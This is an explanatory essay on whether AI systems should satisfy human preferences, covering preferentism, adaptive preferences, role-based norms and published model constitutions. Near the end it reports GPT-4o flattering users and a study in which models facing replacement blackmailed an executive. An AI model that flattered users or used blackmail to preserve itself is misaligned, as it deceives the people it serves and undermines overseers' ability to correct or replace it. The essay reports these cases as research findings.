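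A model might also just repeat what it has read about people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests this with two invented currencies of equal value. The researchers tell a model that people tend to prefer one of them, then see whether it will accept a smaller sum in that currency. A model that did so would be copying a human bias it had no reason to share.

Consistency is a problem even when a language model is used only to report someone else's preferences, as in the interview systems that turn a person's words into utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that no single stable utility function in dollars can reproduce the average of such judgements.

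Training can replace these tendencies quickly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and then measured 0.00009 and 0.0046 on investments the model had not seen in training. The second run took less than an hour. Mazeika and colleagues trained another small model to match a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73% to 91%. Human values can change too, so this doesn't prove that the models have no values. But pairwise choices can't show whether a model has any standard by which it would criticise its own preferences.

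An assistant's risk aversion affects the traveller's money whether or not it is a value, so the measurements are useful either way. Before she lets an assistant book for her, its developer can show it the same two tickets in both orders, reword the request, and add a third ticket that is worse than both. If its choice changes, the developer should fix the inconsistency first or have the assistant ask her whenever two tickets score about the same.

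## Judging whether satisfied preferences are the right goal

Suppose the traveller's assistant has none of the faults described so far. It ranks every journey on sale as she does, distinguishes her mistakes from her wishes, and always books the journey she ranks highest. We would still have to decide whether it should do this, and better estimates of her preferences can't settle that question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name preferentism for the view that it should. They describe a cluster of related assumptions, but the core argument is short:

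1. What a person values shows in what she prefers.
2. An AI system can learn what she prefers from her choices and answers.
3. Therefore an AI system should satisfy her preferences.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If they are true, preferences are good evidence of what she values, as a thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever. But cooling the thermometer would lower the reading without treating the fever. The argument also has to assume that serving a person's values means satisfying her preferences, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

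### The case for satisfying preferences

The economist John Harsanyi defended the assumption in 1977 with a principle he called preference autonomy: a person's own wants are the only standard for what is good for her. If the traveller spends a third of her salary on flights to hear one orchestra, a designer who finds this foolish has no better claim than she does to decide what is good for her.

Analysts can also test their claims about preferences against what people choose. McFadden's team predicted what share of commuters would take the new trains, and empty trains would have shown that the prediction was wrong. A designer's claim that an assistant promotes human dignity can't be tested in this way until someone specifies what would count as failure.

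The strongest reason to make satisfied preferences the goal may be distrust of designers. Every alternative requires somebody to decide which wishes deserve less weight, and in practice that would be a handful of companies. Preference-based methods let people who disagree about how to live get more of what they want without first settling the disagreement. Even *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which criticises this approach, credits it with products such as kidney exchanges and school-choice systems.

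Stuart Russell's well-known proposal in *Human Compatible* (2019) is to build machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, including strangers and the distant future, so his view doesn't assume that people are selfish.

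Much technical work adopts preferentism without arguing for it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and records the assumptions in each.

| What the paper does | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
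| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values without their social context | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as fixed | 53% | 51% |

The researchers found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential publications in the tradition of training on human feedback. The high figures for preferences and utility maximisation therefore partly reflect how the papers were selected. The lack of definitions is more informative, since a paper that uses preference data can still define values. The last two rows are weak evidence because the annotators agreed only about half the time.

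### What a ranking leaves out

Amartya Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) includes a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, B takes the large apple, and A complains. B asks which apple A would have taken. A says the small one, and B points out that A has the small one.

A is angry even though he got the small apple, which he would have chosen himself. Sen explains this by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If A would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because B's pleasure pleases him too, he has lost nothing. But if he would have chosen it out of commitment, he would have been following a rule of politeness even though he would have enjoyed the large one more. His choice would then have been good evidence of what he thought he ought to do, but not of what was good for him.

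Economists can reply, as they do about Bonnie's promise to babysit, that A's ranking already takes politeness into account, so politely taking the small apple and being left with it are different outcomes. The reply works, but the analyst has to know that politeness matters before describing the options that way, so the choice no longer reveals the value by itself.

The omission affects what an assistant does next. Suppose the traveller has promised to take the train with a colleague, and she keeps the promise although the flight's lead of 0.8 is worth 40 euros to her. An assistant that has seen a few such trips estimates that travelling with the colleague is worth 50 euros to her. When the flight becomes 20 euros cheaper, its lead grows to 60 euros and the assistant books it, but she wouldn't break a promise for an extra 20 euros. If the colleague releases her from the promise, she would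 fly even at the old price. The estimate is wrong in both cases because it leaves out her reason for taking the train.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that promises are especially awkward to represent with the usual reward functions. These functions score each step separately and add up the scores, so the designer has to include the promise in the description of every later step. A utility function over whole histories can represent promises easily, but it is so flexible that it can fit any behaviour.

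Concepts such as cruelty and dignity raise a similar problem. Philosophers call them thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a joke cruel is saying that it is bad and roughly why, for example that it humiliates someone who can't answer back. "Better" is a thin concept, which only evaluates. If a rater prefers one joke to another because the second is cruel, the choice records that the rater judged the first joke better, but not the reason.

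The reasons behind people's preferences matter most when circumstances change. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law. Landowners traditionally controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height, and aeroplanes raised the question of whether they could forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because it took little away from landowners and made air travel possible. A program that had learned only that people preferred unlimited ownership to limited ownership could not have inferred that the change was reasonable.

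Defenders of reward learning can answer the objection better today than they could in 2016. A modern reward model usually starts as a language model, which has learned a good deal about how people use the word "cruel" and may apply the concept to new jokes without anyone defining it. This weakens the objection considerably but doesn't remove it. Raters may have rejected the cruel jokes in the data for being cruel or for being crude, and both explanations can fit the same comparisons, even though they imply different ratings for a joke that is cruel but polite.

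Edelman and colleagues add that rankings can't represent moral argument. When a society comes to reject slavery, a model of preferences records that people's ranking of social arrangements has changed, just as it would record a change in fashion. Someone who regards the rejection of slavery as progress is relying on reasons that the ranking doesn't contain.

They also doubt that anyone can learn preferences without a theory of values. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, and a designer needs some idea of what integrity is to know that a question about telling the truth when it hurts a friend is a good test of it. Open interviews reduce this problem because the person can raise integrity herself, but the interviewer still has to decide which of her remarks to follow up.

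### Preferences that an assistant might not satisfy

Some preferences seem to be poor guides to what is good even for the person who has them. Suppose a wheelchair user has been stranded at so many stations that she no longer wants to travel. An assistant could satisfy that preference by never suggesting a trip. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has scaled down their wishes to fit what was available.

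Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. These were reports about health rather than choices, but a system that relied on them would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

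Other preferences rest on false beliefs, and some are malicious. Suppose a platform can humiliate one person to amuse 1,000 viewers. If each viewer gains 0.01 units of utility and the victim loses 5, total utility rises by 5, so a system that maximised the total would humiliate the victim.

The usual reply to the first two problems is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were informed and thinking clearly. This works well for plain mistakes of fact, such as the traveller's false belief about her flight's emissions, which the assistant can correct.

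The reply is less convincing for adaptive preferences. The wheelchair user may know all the facts about trains, including that they have failed her. We can call her wish to stay at home distorted only if we have a view about which circumstances people should be able to take for granted. Edelman and colleagues argue that every method of correcting preferences relies on such outside judgements, because a ranking can't determine which conditions distort it. These judgements can be wrong. Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, objects to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. An assistant that kept urging this woman to travel might be correcting an injustice or insulting her.

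Full information may not produce a single answer either. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that one person could experience every life open to her and then compare them fairly, since living one life changes how she would experience the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the related problem that people can change what they value without learning any new facts. A woman who takes up a religious life at forty isn't necessarily better informed than she was at thirty, so telling an assistant to follow her informed preferences doesn't determine whether it should serve her earlier or later values.

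Better information does little to remove malicious preferences, because a sadist can be well informed and still want others to suffer. Harsanyi excluded sadistic, envious and resentful preferences from the total. Russell would also let designers cautiously discount them. This seems right, but it means that designers must sometimes judge which preferences count. A defender of preference satisfaction can reply that this one narrow exception gives designers far less power than choosing a complete moral theory would.

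The exception doesn't cover every case. Viewers may enjoy a humiliating programme because it is funny, without wishing anyone harm, and their small gains could still add up to more than the victim's loss. Many people would say the victim has a right not to be treated this way, however much the viewers gain in total. Gabriel warns that reinforcement learning may be better suited to moral theories that maximise a quantity than to theories of rights, so the choice of technique could influence which values developers manage to encode.

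Satisfying a person's preferences is most justified as a goal when the decision mainly affects her, she understands it, and she had decent options when she formed those preferences. Critics accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, count travel planning among the narrow tasks that suit reward learning.

### Goals that could replace preferences

Sotala tries to define values by how the brain produces them. People learn to group situations that have led to rewards, such as food, company or moral approval, under shared concepts. Those concepts pick up a positive or negative feeling, and in time people care about them for their own sake. On this definition, the traveller's concern for the climate is a concept with a feeling attached, and the strength of that feeling depends on the context.

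An AI system would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. Before acting, it would check whether she would approve of the action itself. If she hates the idea of having her brain rewired to make her easier to please, the system may not do it.

The definition gives some structure to what economists treat as a black box, but it is a sketch. Sotala focuses on what people like rather than what they merely want, because cravings seem less important, and calls this choice a conjecture. The theory doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and it made no new testable predictions. Sotala also suggests that a system might nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their present values permit it, but a persuasive assistant could probably obtain that permission.

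Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system's goal should come from its role. The system would follow standards suited to that role, and the people affected would negotiate those standards. We already judge doctors and travel agents partly by the standards of their roles. A travel agent who hides a commission has done wrong even if the customer is delighted with the holiday. On their account, a good general-purpose assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants and leaves hard choices to her. It puts her considered values ahead of her passing requests, and it refuses to harm others on her behalf.

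They argue that much RLHF already works this way under a misleading name. Raters usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, which are standards for a good assistant, rather than report which answer they would like to receive. This changes who should do the rating. If most raters don't notice an antisemitic allusion, a majority vote will teach the system that it is harmless, so a developer might reasonably give more weight to people who recognise it. Similarly, a living author might deserve a veto over stories copied from their work, even if users would enjoy them.

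There are fewer standards for a role than there are preferences, and people can debate the standards in public. But "assistant" covers roles as different as a butler and a family doctor, whose standards differ on, for example, whether to comment when someone wants a third whisky. Because real negotiations are slow, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to use standards that people would agree to if they negotiated. Developers must then predict an agreement nobody has made, and that prediction is about as hard to check as one about someone's idealised preferences.

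Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried asking people about their values directly in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). Their method, moral graph elicitation, begins with a language model interviewing each participant about a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks a chatbot for advice. The model asks what the participant would pay attention to in choosing a good reply. The researchers describe participants who first gave answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" but on reflection named considerations such as whether the girl could talk to trusted people with more life experience.

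The program writes up these considerations as values. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. Each judgement becomes an arrow in a graph, and an algorithm finds the values that the judgements favour overall.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. On the abortion question, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts.

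Those figures are impressive for such a topic, but they measure whether people accepted a procedure they had just taken part in, and the study did not train a chatbot on the result. The method also filters out slogans and anything valued only as a means to something else. A participant who believes that obeying scripture is itself part of a good life could fairly complain that the interview had replaced her value with a milder one.

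Edelman and colleagues, including all three researchers behind that study, generalise the idea as "thick models of value". Such a model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values are correct, much as grammar restricts sentences without deciding what people should say. It might require that a value be part of living well and not just useful for something else, or that a community actually practise a norm. It might also accept a new value only if it corrects a fault in an old one. In their example, someone torn between honesty and tact comes to value respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

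Smart and colleagues want researchers to draw on anthropology, which studies values as people live them in particular societies. They quote David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people "represent the importance of their own actions to themselves". Their argument is a useful warning against assuming that one culture's shopping habits reflect human nature, but they don't turn it into a procedure developers could follow.

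### Asking about principles instead of options

All these proposals still require finding out what people think. Sotala's system needs a map of each person's concepts, and an assistant that follows the norms of its role still has to learn whether a particular user prefers the window seat. Many of the problems with asking people about options also arise when asking them about principles.

The traveller might give her assistant the principle "take the climate seriously". She could sincerely endorse it with a weight on carbon of 0.004 per kilogram, at which she mostly flies, or with a weight above 0.0104, at which she mostly takes the train. To find out which she means, the assistant has to ask how many extra hours of travel she would accept to avoid 125 kilograms of carbon, which is a choice experiment again.

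Principles can also conceal disagreement, as truthfulness did in the PRISM survey. A developer who counted votes for "be truthful" would find near-unanimity, but acting on one meaning of the phrase would disappoint everyone who meant another. Some statements are too vague to apply. Edelman and colleagues cite "The AI should be fun", which came from a public consultation. They also worry that slogans such as "Family Values" may express loyalty to a political side more than any view about chatbots. Similarly, people who offered about 80 dollars however many birds it would save were expressing an attitude more than a view of how much saving that number was worth.

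Stating a principle requires no sacrifice, so people may endorse nobler principles than they would live by. Interviewing people can also give them convictions they did not hold before, especially when a fluent language model suggests the wording. Judgements that one value is wiser than another are pairwise comparisons, so majorities can judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The same kind of cycle can occur when people compare chatbot answers.

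One clear advantage of principles is that people can correct them more easily than numerical weights. If the traveller sees "takes the climate seriously, but not at the cost of missing dinner with her children" in her assistant's settings, she can correct it, but she can't do much with a weight of 0.004.

### What developers write down

AI companies already combine written principles with comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method in which a chatbot first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles. A language model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the developers fit a reward model to the results. In the original experiments, the AI compared answers for harmlessness and humans compared them for helpfulness. The method replaces many of the human raters with written principles,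 but it still uses a choice model, so it keeps that model's faults and adds any errors in how the AI judge interprets the principles.

Anthropic's current approach relies much more on explanation. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a long document that mostly gives reasons, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. It ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness, and it treats helpfulness as attending to a user's deeper goals, autonomy and long-term well-being as well as her immediate request. It also asks Claude to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position, which is close to the idea of role-based norms. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

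OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times since. The Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things, and it illustrates many of its rules with examples of better and worse answers. Neither company tells its models only to satisfy the user.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank answers to contested questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. It reported that they mostly agreed with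 the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't. In both cases, the company chose the questions and decided what to adopt.

Edelman and colleagues criticise such documents as "values-as-text". In their example, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and the word "helpful" doesn't specify which. If the developer then adds "but be safe", nobody can predict how the two instructions will interact. Edelman and colleagues contrast this with law, which has procedures for interpretation and a record of precedents.

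The criticism fits the short lists of 2022 better than the newer documents, whose explanations and worked examples partly serve as precedents. A developer still can't prove how a model will apply a paragraph of English to a case nobody foresaw. The distrust of designers that supports preferentism also applies to constitutions, but a published constitution at least lets outsiders see what a company has chosen, which they can't see from a reward model's weights.

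### What models know and what they do

Written principles are useful only if the model understands them. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie was dangerous because it took every wish literally, a mistake current language models seldom make. By learning to predict enormous amounts of text during pretraining, a model learns how people use words such as "cruel" and "fair". *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 situations with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95.

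Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that such results should make people more hopeful. Researchers had feared that nobody could write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and GPT-4 could already tell them apart about as well as most people in ordinary cases. Developers could use such a model to judge what another system does, as they do today with AI feedback.

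Critics replied that they had never expected an advanced system to misunderstand people. Rob Bensinger had put their worry in the title of a 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A system can predict exactly what we would call cruel and still have no tendency to avoid it, and a skilled bully needs the same knowledge to be cruel. Understanding does make it much easier to state a goal, but training still has to make the system pursue that goal, and keep pursuing it when there is an easier way to get a high score.

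In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, even though the company's Model Spec had included a rule against sycophancy since February and the model could certainly have explained what flattery is.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to email in simulated companies. Some of the models learned that an executive planned to replace them, and blackmailed him. Several wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical before doing it. An explicit instruction against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. The results show that a model can describe a moral rule correctly and break it in the same piece of reasoning. They don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to leave few alternatives.

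Pretraining also provides much less information about individuals than about people in general. A model's predictions can correlate highly with average ratings even if they are wrong for everyone with unusual views, and the average depends on who wrote the text and who answered the survey. Without data about the traveller, a language model can probably predict that she dislikes delays and would rather not harm the climate, but it can't infer whether her weight on carbon is 0.004 or 0.0104, or that she has promised a colleague to take the train on Thursday.
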